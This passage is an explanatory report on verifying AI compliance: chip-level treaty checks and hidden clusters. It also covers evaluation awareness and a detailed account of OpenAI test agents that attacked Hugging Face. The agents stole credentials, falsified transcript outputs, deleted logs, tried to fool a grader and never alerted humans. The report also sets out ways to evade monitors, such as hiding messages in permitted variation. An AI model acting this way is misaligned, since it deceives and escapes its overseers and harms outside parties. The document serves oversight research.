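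In at least one pilot, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests using chip security features. The pilot tested a cooperative company's model, which is far easier than checking a hostile state's declarations. Funding has been small for a problem of this size. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of verification devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for verification hardware more generally.

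The six layers are probably less independent than they look. Whistleblowers, interviews and human spies all depend on enough people knowing about the violation. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. A state could select a much smaller group and watch it closely, which would weaken all three layers at once. The group could shrink further as AI systems take over more of the engineering. But these three layers still make the technical ones harder to defeat, because a state that tampers with sensors needs technicians who know about the tampering.

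### How a tap and a re-run expose a false declaration

Suppose a treaty forbids training models on dangerous biological data. A developer declares that its cluster spent the whole of June training a customer-service model, but for six days the chips were really training a forbidden biology model. The cluster saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model's weights, every ten minutes, which divides the month into 4,320 intervals. The verifier could combine two of Baker and colleagues' methods as follows:

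1. Throughout June, taps on the links between servers copy random samples of the traffic and record the time of each. The samples include numbers passing between chips and some of the instructions that the chips run.
2. In July, the developer submits its training code, its data in the order of use, and its checkpoints, and commits to all of them with hashes so that it can't change them later.
3. The verifier picks intervals at random. For each one, a secure cluster loads the first checkpoint, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
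4. The secure cluster also compares the numbers produced in the re-run with those that the taps recorded at that time.

The developer has to declare something for the six days. If it invents checkpoints, the re-run in step 3 will produce different weights. If it submits real checkpoints from customer-service training that it did on other chips, step 3 will succeed, but step 4 will fail because the taps recorded numbers from the biology model. It could instead claim that the chips were idle, but idle chips should have produced no traffic for the taps to record.

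Each method makes up for a weakness in the other. Re-running a calculation shows that it gives the declared result, but not that these chips did it in June. A tap can show that the chips were active then, but its recordings are very hard to interpret without a declaration to compare them with. Baker and colleagues describe the general problem of checking tapped data against declared code as unsolved.

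Taps are also difficult to install where they would be most useful. Traffic between chips can reach a terabyte per second over proprietary connections, some of them inside the chip's own package. Traffic between servers is roughly ten times slower and easier to reach, but it reveals less. Even there, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it can record only a sample. If the traffic is encrypted, the developer must make the keys available inside the secure cluster.

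A developer could also try to defeat the re-run check. Its "training" code might copy finished weights hidden in the data file into the model, so that the re-run would match perfectly although no training had taken place. The developer might also join pieces of different training runs and present them as one. Only the joins would look wrong, and a random sample would probably miss them.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier require the code to have the normal structure of a training program, and check every interval for joins with a test that takes little compute. They also suggest requiring random starting weights and a random data order, which would defeat any trick that relies on a carefully chosen data order. But a random order doesn't suit training in which the model generates its own data as it learns, and researchers have done only limited testing of these defences.

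Re-running a computation doesn't always reproduce the reported result exactly, even when the governed party reported it honestly, because chips can round numbers differently from one run to the next. The verifier has to allow for small differences, and a careful cheat can keep its discrepancies small enough to pass.

### How many intervals to check

The secure cluster would be much smaller than the one it checks, so it can re-run only a sample. If a share *p* of the intervals contains a violation, and the verifier makes *k* random checks that always recognise one, the probability of finding at least one is

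*D* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 1% of intervals contain a violation, 100 checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and 300 checks have a 95% chance. In the example, the violation fills 20% of June, so 14 checks are enough for a 95% chance. The number of checks needed barely depends on the total number of intervals, so 300 checks would work nearly as well for a year as for a month.

Sampling is much better at detecting violations of rules on large-scale computing than at finding a single brief act. A violation that occupies thousands of chips for months will fill many intervals, and a few hundred checks should reach some of them. But 300 checks would have only about a 7% chance of finding a violation that needed just one interval out of 4,320.

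The formula also assumes that the developer can't predict the sample. Predictable checks fail for the same reason as the hospital's announced audits, so the verifier should choose the intervals after the developer has committed to its records.

Checks can also miss violations that look normal. If a check recognises only half of the violations it encounters, the verifier needs about 600 checks to reach 95%. If forbidden work produces the same evidence as permitted work, the check recognises no violations, and running more checks won't help.

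The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. If each check wrongly flags an honest developer 1% of the time, the developer has a 95% chance of at least one false accusation over 300 checks. At one false alarm in 10,000 checks, that chance falls to 3%. The verifier could investigate every alarm, but even a temporary accusation could do damage in a dispute between rival states.

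The hospital could use this method to find out which model writes its discharge letters. The vendor would record the random settings behind each letter, and an auditor with access to the approved model would re-run 300 letters chosen at random. If the vendor had used a cheaper model for 1% of the letters, the auditor would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of those. The check would not rely on keys inside the vendor's chips, so stolen keys would not defeat it.

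### Adding up the chip-hours

A re-run tests the work a developer declared, but the cluster may also have done undeclared work. A verifier without complete taps can look for this by measuring the chips' total work and subtracting what the declared jobs would have needed. Baker and colleagues call this *compute accounting*, and it works much like the plutonium balance.

Suppose electricity meters show that 10,000 chips were active for all 720 hours of June, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. The developer declares a training run of 8.64 × 10²⁴ operations, and a re-run supports that figure. Each chip can do at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, but real programs never reach that maximum because chips spend time waiting for data. Whether the declared run accounts for all the chip-hours depends on how efficient the verifier assumes the developer was.

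| Assumed share of maximum speed | Chip-hours the declared run explains | Chip-hours unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 7.2 million | None |
| 40% | 6.0 million | 1.2 million |
| 50% | 4.8 million | 2.4 million |

The same evidence could come from an honest developer with mediocre engineers or from a dishonest developer that has good engineers and used a third of the cluster for something else. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming high efficiency, so that a skilled cheat gains nothing. Because this assumption would cause false alarms about less efficient honest developers, they also suggest helping those developers reach that efficiency.

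Power readings could narrow the range, because different kinds of work draw power in different patterns. But the energy a chip needs for each operation depends on the program, the cooling and the age of the chip. When Meta trained Llama 3, it found that the cluster's speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Someone might also be able to disguise forbidden work by giving it the power pattern of permitted work. A verifier can tolerate these margins of error when looking for a violation that uses a third of a cluster, but probably not when looking for one that uses 2%.

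### Recording everything that leaves the building

Even when taps and sensors work well, the developer may fear that the verifier has built them to spy, and the verifier may fear that the developer has rigged them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that records all traffic in and out of a data centre and contains no processor that both sides have to trust.

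Their solution relies on passive optical splitters, pieces of glass that divide a beam of light in two. A splitter does no computing, so it is hard to rig. It lets each side watch what the other's processors send, without being able to interfere. The gateway would work as follows:

1. Every cable between the cluster and the outside world passes through the gateway, and guards or cameras make sure that there are no others.
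2. A component called a *warden* overwrites the parts of each data packet in which a sender could hide a message, such as freely chosen connection numbers. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry a message too.
3. The warden needs random numbers for this, and whoever chose them could use them to send signals. The two sides therefore generate them jointly. Each commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them.
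4. A processor computes hashes of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A splitter gives the developer a copy, so that it can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes, and the developer has to send the original data to a secure facility. The facility re-runs the work and checks that it produces the same hashes.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting of 0.1% of the records. The developer has to keep the original data, an estimated maximum of 1,260 petabytes a year for a cluster of 100,000 chips. Hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Simple measures, such as not storing a full data packet for every word fragment, could cut the storage needed by orders of magnitude.

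The most serious leak Cankaya and colleagues found is through the model's own answers. Because re-runs don't match exactly, the verifier has to accept small variations, and a developer could use these to hide a message in ordinary text. They put the capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full speed could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Fake hardware failures, by comparison, could carry only about one kilobit a day. The best remedy would be to make the re-runs match exactly, and the paper cites recent software that does this under fixed conditions.

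No one has yet tested the design in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues built a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, while their model cluster would send out about 320 gigabits a second. They point out that stock exchanges and military networks already use the kinds of fast equipment the design needs, and they expect a small demonstration to take little more than a few months of engineers' time. That estimate seems plausible for the gateway, but the demonstration would not test whether anyone can guard a large building well enough to rule out a hidden cable or radio.

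The gateway also monitors only the data centre's boundary, so it can make it hard to take a forbidden model out, but it doesn't directly show that nobody trained one inside. A state might run such a model in the same data centre and, if it needed only short answers, get them out through channels too small to close. Cankaya and colleagues say detecting this would require additional taps or compute accounting inside the cluster.

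### Finding the clusters that nobody declared

None of these devices can help with a cluster that the verifier doesn't know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and asked how well their measures would work as the forbidden amount of computing shrank. They divided enforcement into keeping control of monitored chips, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones.

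Koopmanschap and Barten rate monitored chips as controllable even at small scales, because inspectors who remain in doubt can have the power cut off. They also expect that governments can track new chips, since only a handful of companies make the essential parts. In both cases they assess only technical feasibility and assume that states cooperate. They do not consider how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

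Hidden clusters are the hardest to measure from outside, and the difficulty depends on their size. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from outside | Prospects if nobody is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment on an unusually small building | Mostly detectable |
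| 1,000 | 1 MW | Coolers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Nothing distinctive to see |

The boundary at 10,000 H100-equivalents is uncertain because it rests on a single analysis of satellite images. The software detected every data centre above 10 MW and missed every one below, but there were only four of those. Intelligence agencies may be better at detecting clusters, but a state that actively hides its cluster could also make it harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

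Sales records provide a rough check on who owns advanced AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder can also be traced, but that would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

Whether outside measurement is good enough depends on the rule being enforced. Some of the proposals would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach that limit, and 10,000 would need about eight years. Breaking such a ban would therefore require a cluster large enough to have a fair chance of being noticed. The strictest proposal sets the limit at 10²⁴, which 1,000 chips could reach in a month inside a building that looks ordinary from above. It would also require monitoring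 of clusters with as few as 16 H100 chips.

Developers can also spread their work over many small sites, and better algorithms steadily reduce the computing needed for a given ability. Baker and colleagues reply that a verifier could track chips from the factory onwards, whatever size of cluster they end up in, and that a widely scattered project needs more people who might talk. They accept that verification can't hold back a given level of ability indefinitely, but think it can monitor the most advanced systems while societies prepare defences against what those systems can do. This reply seems fair, but it means a treaty based on counting chips would probably become less effective over time, whereas a bomb will always need several kilograms of fissile material.

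### Secrets and abuse of power

To have a declaration verified, a developer has to supply its weights, code and data, which a rival could use immediately if it stole them. Baker and colleagues propose keeping these in a secure cluster guarded by both sides. The verifier would provide the computers so that it could trust the results, and the developer would control what information left the cluster, which might be only the words "pass" or "fail". But the less information leaves, the harder it is for the verifier to investigate anything unexpected.

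Even hashes can reveal more than intended, as with the patient numbers in the hospital's log. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if each hash covered fewer than seven tokens of ordinary text, a verifier with one specialised chip could recover the text within a month by trying likely combinations. They recommend hashing at least ten tokens together.

Monitoring equipment could also become a tool of control. Some proposals would make chips or servers refuse to run forbidden work, and whoever held the keys could use this to shut down a competitor or an opposition group. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or having chips on the developer's side issue the permits while the verifier only watches. They would also exempt small clusters, which would spare most businesses and private users, and they advise against developing better lie detectors. These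 safeguards could restrain a foreign verifier, but they would do less to restrain a government that installed the equipment under a treaty and later changed the rules for its own citizens.

The most powerful states have also accepted much less inspection than an AI agreement would require of them. According to *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA's conclusions about the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France covered only selected facilities, under voluntary agreements. The strict safeguards that proponents take as their model apply to states without nuclear weapons. The arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a partial precedent. The two countries told each other where their nuclear bases were and inspected each other directly, but the inspectors were mainly counting missiles and didn't need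 to see the other side's most valuable designs.

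## What happens when the system adapts to being observed?

The methods described so far work best on a system that behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. But a car or an AI model may behave well only when it detects a test, so a verifier doesn't see how it usually behaves. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this for about six years. An agent may also alter the record of its actions so that it no longer matches what happened. AI agents at OpenAI did this on a small scale in July 2026, during an attack on another company.

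### Cars that recognised the laboratory

US regulators relied on a laboratory test when approving cars for sale. In the test, the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds and instruments analyse the exhaust. The sequence is public, and Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised it. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company in September 2015, it said the software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If these matched the official test, the engine ran in a mode that kept nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants, within the legal limit. On the road, the engine switched to another mode and emitted up to 40 times the limit.

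The laboratory's instruments accurately measured the cars' low emissions on the rollers, so more tests of the same kind would have produced more passes.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University found that two Volkswagen diesel cars that had passed laboratory tests exceeded the US limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. In a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, they fitted portable instruments to the exhaust pipes of three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit.

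The portable instrument succeeded because it measured the emissions the rule limited, in the conditions the rule was meant for, and because Volkswagen's software could not detect it. The researchers did not need to see the software to find the excess emissions, but they could not tell from the road measurements what caused them. The BMW's results made faulty equipment an unlikely explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them. California's regulator tested the recalled cars, found that they still exceeded the limit, and varied the laboratory test to find out why. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its models for the following year. About 482,000 cars in the United States and about 11 million worldwide had the software.

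The case was unusually easy to prove, partly because the excess was enormous and present on almost every drive, so three cars were enough. An agent that exports a patient's record once in 10,000 tasks could easily behave perfectly throughout a comparable trial. The manufacturer also did not expect the measurement. European regulators have since added road tests to their approval process, but a manufacturer that knows how those tests work could try to recognise them too.

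The hospital's record system logs the agent's ordinary work, so that log is the hospital's nearest equivalent to the portable instrument. A demonstration that the vendor arranges is closer to a test on the rollers.

### Models that mention the test

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise tests, but an AI model can learn to do so without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that the share of test cases in which a model showed this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. They measured this by checking whether the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated.

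That method counts only what the model writes down. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, which would make the figure too low, or mention the possibility and then ignore it, which would make the figure a poor guide to behaviour. But the same research also found causal evidence that awareness affects behaviour. Models were less likely to break rules covertly when their reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it did not. Rising awareness could therefore improve a model's test results without improving its behaviour outside tests.

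OpenAI and Apollo trained the o3 model to avoid covert rule-breaking, and its rate of such behavior in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. Some of that drop may have come from the model getting better at recognizing tests, and the 0.4% figure alone doesn't show how much.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured awareness by giving models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where guessing would score 0.5. This measures whether a model can tell tests from real use when asked, not whether it does so unprompted.

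A developer with access to the weights can also test whether a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour. In its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from September 2025, Anthropic reported that the model voiced suspicion of a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with that suspicion, misbehaviour rose in some cases. The hospital would have to rely on the developer's account of such a result, because it could not run the test without the weights.

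These are all measurements of 2025 models. They can't be ranked against each other, because 20.6% and 13% come from different collections of tests and 0.83 is not a percentage. None of them shows how often a model would misbehave in real use.

### Agents that expected an inspector

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, knew they were in a test. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability.

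Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they shared an internal software repository and used it as a message board.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. It was written by Wijk and Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which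 OpenAI sells.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they wrote in their reasoning that a grader would read their transcripts to check whether they had used the intended flaw. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI did not run, and attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the check worked. An AI classifier tagged 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, though Wijk and colleagues did not have time to review the tags closely.

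The prospect of an inspection, which customers and regulators usually hope will deter violations, here led agents to try to falsify the evidence. It restrained them a little, since they held back a flag that would have passed, but it didn't lead them to report that their tasks were impossible.

The agents also did not report each other. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did.

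The test also failed to represent ordinary use, but in the opposite direction from Volkswagen's. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised outside systems while attempting ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the software and instructions that OpenAI gives customers could reduce the rate to less than 1% of its original level. If that result holds up, the agents behaved much worse in the test than they would have in a product. The figure is OpenAI's own and may not apply to other tasks.

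### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity before it reached Hugging Face. This table combines the two companies' accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What somebody noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | An OpenAI monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents and a message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
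| 5 July | An alert followed an outage, and staff found that somebody had taken administrator control of the repository | OpenAI rebuilt the repository and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face had found the intruder | It cut off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
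| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared findings | They linked the two investigations, and OpenAI went public on 21 July |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents four days after that disclosure and a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

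The May and June warnings were based on accurate, timely evidence that OpenAI's own staff had. On 27 June, staff identified the right test and the message board, but they did not stop the test, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the message board's significance. Better logs would not have solved that problem. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

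OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but OpenAI improved the system after studying this incident, so catching the same incident is an easy test. An alert also helps only if staff respond well to it, and the June alert shows how easily they can decide that nothing needs to stop.

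### Four records of the same attack

Investigators had four main records to work from.

| Record | Who produced it | What it was best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' transcripts | OpenAI's systems, from the agents' reasoning, commands and results | What each agent did and the reasons it wrote down | Agents falsified some results, and some stretches were missing |
| Copy of the message board | The agents themselves | How the agents coordinated | Agents might have deleted messages before OpenAI made the copy |
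| OpenAI's alerts | Monitoring tools | Showing that something was wrong | They gave little explanation |
| Hugging Face's platform logs | Hugging Face's systems | What reached Hugging Face | They did not cover what happened inside OpenAI |

The transcripts and the message board were by far the most detailed records, and also the ones the agents could most easily influence. Hugging Face was in a similar position. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account of how it recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face took them from logs the agents had left on an outside server, then correlated them with its own platform logs. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent, and Hugging Face used another developer's AI model, GLM-5.2, to decipher most of it.

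Both the victim and the developer reconstructed events mainly from material the agents had left behind. Hugging Face's own logs were the nearest thing to external telemetry, but they were not fully out of the agents' reach, because the agents had taken complete control of at least one of the company's production machines.

The alert of 19 July also came nearly too late. Less than three hours after the monitoring tool raised it, the agents stole a large collection of OpenAI's stored secrets. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, these included credentials for the tool itself. OpenAI does not report that the agents used the credentials to interfere with monitoring. If they had used them that way a day earlier, the tool might never have raised the alert.

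It took several records to connect OpenAI to the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because of the intrusion. That match alone was weak evidence, because agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, where a different intruder could have found them too. But Hugging Face's findings also included the network name of OpenAI's repository and the same account at the outside service, and two unrelated intruders would be very unlikely to share all three.

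Reconciling the two companies' records worked within a day once somebody tried it. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion four days earlier, and OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on the second of those days. But OpenAI was asking whether it was itself a victim, and nobody compared the evidence that would have shown that it wasn't.

### Measuring how much was missing

Wijk and colleagues tested this evidence more thoroughly than most outside investigators can. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

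During the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. A search like this finds agents that did what the searcher already had in mind. The investigators couldn't tell from the transcripts how many others existed.

To find out, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only three of those. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six. Since 15 messages are too few for a reliable percentage, OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 and traced 25% of them. Allowing for authors that the search had missed, it estimated that the 285 transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

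After the investigators submitted a draft report naming this gap as a limitation, OpenAI invited them back to look at a fuller set. This time OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym agent whose transcript mentioned the message board in the relevant week. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, for a combined total of about 1,300.

The investigators then repeated the test with 100 new messages. They traced 93 of them to the exact actions that produced them. For another six, they identified the agent but not the action, usually because part of the agent's transcript was missing. They could not trace the remaining message. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it.

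If investigators can trace 93 messages in a sample of 100, the true share of traceable messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. That is still a large improvement on 30%, and it changed the findings. Wijk and colleagues learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts.

The two records also filled gaps in each other. The computers running the agents sometimes reset themselves, which wiped the latest part of an agent's transcript and memory, but the messages it had sent stayed on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from one such agent, which later wrote in its reasoning that it had found messages from itself that it did not remember sending.

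However, the test started from messages on the main board, so it measured coverage only of agents that used that board. It could not sample deleted messages, or agents that worked alone or communicated only by other means. Wijk and colleagues found agents sharing files through outside services and Hugging Face itself. They think these channels carried a small minority of the relevant communication, but they base that on searches of the same transcripts.

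The transcripts also did not record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had looked up the current time. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and tried to predict them. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so most of the hidden times had other known times nearby, which made them easier to predict. The investigators warn that other estimates may also be wrong by hours.

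The main times Wijk and colleagues report agree closely with OpenAI's. They put the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, the first extraction of data from a Hugging Face server at about 04:40 on 11 July, and the first execution of the agents' own commands there at about 16:00 that day. OpenAI gives 09:41, 04:38 and 16:07. The accounts disagree about how many credentials the agent found on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues report two, while OpenAI reports 14. The agreement on times is reassuring, but the accounts are not fully independent, since OpenAI supplied the transcripts and the investigators relied on both companies for some technical details of the attack.

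### How far the falsification went

At least 96 of the transcripts, just over 7%, contained results that an agent had deliberately falsified. The falsified parts show an agent running a different command from the one the computer ran, or output that the command did not produce. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST".

Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment. They found no transcript in which an agent used the method to hide something important. But their count is probably too low, because the AI classifier that searched for falsified results missed some cases, including one by the agent that founded the message board.

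Several things limited the damage. Falsifying a result required earlier steps, which stayed visible in the transcript. The agents announced their progress to each other on the message board. They also described their plans openly in their written reasoning, which they showed no interest in altering. Wijk and colleagues could therefore compare a suspicious result with what the agent had written just before and after it.

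Many of the agents wanted to alter the record of what they had done, because they had already seen the flag by illegitimate means and believed that the imagined grader would find the evidence. Some edited or deleted log files they could reach, but this had no apparent effect because OpenAI's system recorded the real transcripts separately.

OpenAI and the outside investigators describe the tampering differently. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues say that agents altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different record. OpenAI does not say whether they do, and the investigators guessed that a grader would have used transcripts like theirs. This matters because OpenAI's plan to prevent another incident relies heavily on monitors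 that read what agents think and do.

The investigators also could not rule out deletions from the message board. They saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed, and the agents had little reason to keep trying. But the agents took administrator control of the repository on 13 July and again on 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. An administrator could have removed messages without leaving a noticeable gap. Nobody had a reason to arrange outside checks on a message board that was not supposed to exist, but if OpenAI had sent a hash of its contents to an outside witness every day, the investigators could at least have checked that the messages from the week of the attack were still there.

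### Analysts from the same family

The transcripts were too long for people to read, with many running to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to AI agents. The agents used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided for free, and produced more than a thousand pages.

The analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand. But the source material was so hard to interpret that they often had to accept the analysts' conclusions, and they expect that errors remain.

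Bias may be a bigger problem than carelessness. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had given the agent approval.

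Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that an analyst lied to them, though they saw no sign of it. A model from another developer would have been a more independent analyst, as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 shows, but it might have made just as many honest mistakes. Getting agreement to give another company's model access to OpenAI's confidential transcripts would also have been harder.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. People can check a count of messages or a quotation from a transcript, but a claim that deceptive reasoning was rare is much harder to check because it depends on the analysts having recognised deception wherever it occurred. The finding that agents seldom tried to deceive humans has this problem, and the investigators acknowledge that their searches could have missed stronger examples.

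### Good enough for these agents

On a favourable reading, the records served their purpose. Investigators established which models took part, how the agents organised themselves, what they were trying to get from Hugging Face and roughly when each step happened. They also measured the gaps in the evidence and found the falsified results. They had a written record of the agents' reasoning, which few investigations of human hackers have.

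The less favourable reading is that the records survived because the agents were trying to fool an automated grader, not the people who later read the records. They coordinated on a board that anyone with access could read, explained their intentions in plain language, and rarely wrote about avoiding human attention. On 13 July, some of them began to sign their messages cryptographically so that other agents could confirm who had sent them. These signatures also help investigators establish where the messages came from.

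A more careful adversary could have kept incriminating plans out of its written reasoning, deleted its messages once it had the power to, and falsified results only at the few moments that mattered. Investigators would then have learned much less from the transcripts and the message board, and found fewer contradictions by comparing them. They would have had to rely mostly on records outside the agents' control, such as network alerts and the Hugging Face logs that the agents could not reach. These were enough to show that an intrusion had happened, but probably not to explain it.

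Wijk and colleagues argue reasonably that no such adversary was hiding among these agents. The experiments they found were clumsy, and agents that had progressed from there to tampering without a trace would probably have left some attempts of intermediate quality. This argument is persuasive for agents that learn by trial and error in front of each other, as these did, but less so for a model that had already learned to tamper during training and had no need to practise. That is a real possibility, because OpenAI found that the research model had been trained while earlier agents were using the repository to exchange messages, and that such communication became more serious as training went on.

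Both readings fit the same facts, and which one matters depends on how the records are used. The records were good enough for understanding what happened in July. A company that wants to rely on transcripts to control its next model should assume that the model may be more careful, and should focus on records that the model cannot write to.

### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation. It agreed with METR and Redwood on seven questions and chose the period the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. These limits excluded the activity in May, the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report.

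The choice of dates can be criticized for leaving out the first warning, in May. The terms also did not allow the investigators to assess how OpenAI had handled any of the warnings, so what is publicly known about them comes mainly from OpenAI. The period also ended just as the agents were gaining the most power over the records. By 19 July, they had administrator access to the repository and to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. If any agent erased evidence, it most likely did so in those six days, for which the investigators had no transcripts.

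The investigators also faced limits within the agreed period. They could not run the research model that had driven most of the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away. They could ask for data but not retrieve it themselves, so they relied on OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 of the more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in their private report. It also removed details of how it had trained the research model, which would help readers judge whether other models might behave the same way.

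Wijk and colleagues are candid about these pressures. They took no payment apart from the free computing, and they say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. They also write that METR's dependence on good relationships with AI companies influenced some of their judgements about wording and redactions, as did their wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They stand by their findings, and they praise OpenAI for its openness and for supplying more data when they asked.

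Both parts of that statement matter. OpenAI let outsiders into a live investigation, and the fuller set of transcripts it was willing to provide greatly improved the result. But investigators who need to be invited back have a reason to be gentle, even when they admit it. The report is most reliable where it gives counts and describes its own gaps. If it doesn't mention a subject, that is weaker evidence, because the subject may have been out of scope.

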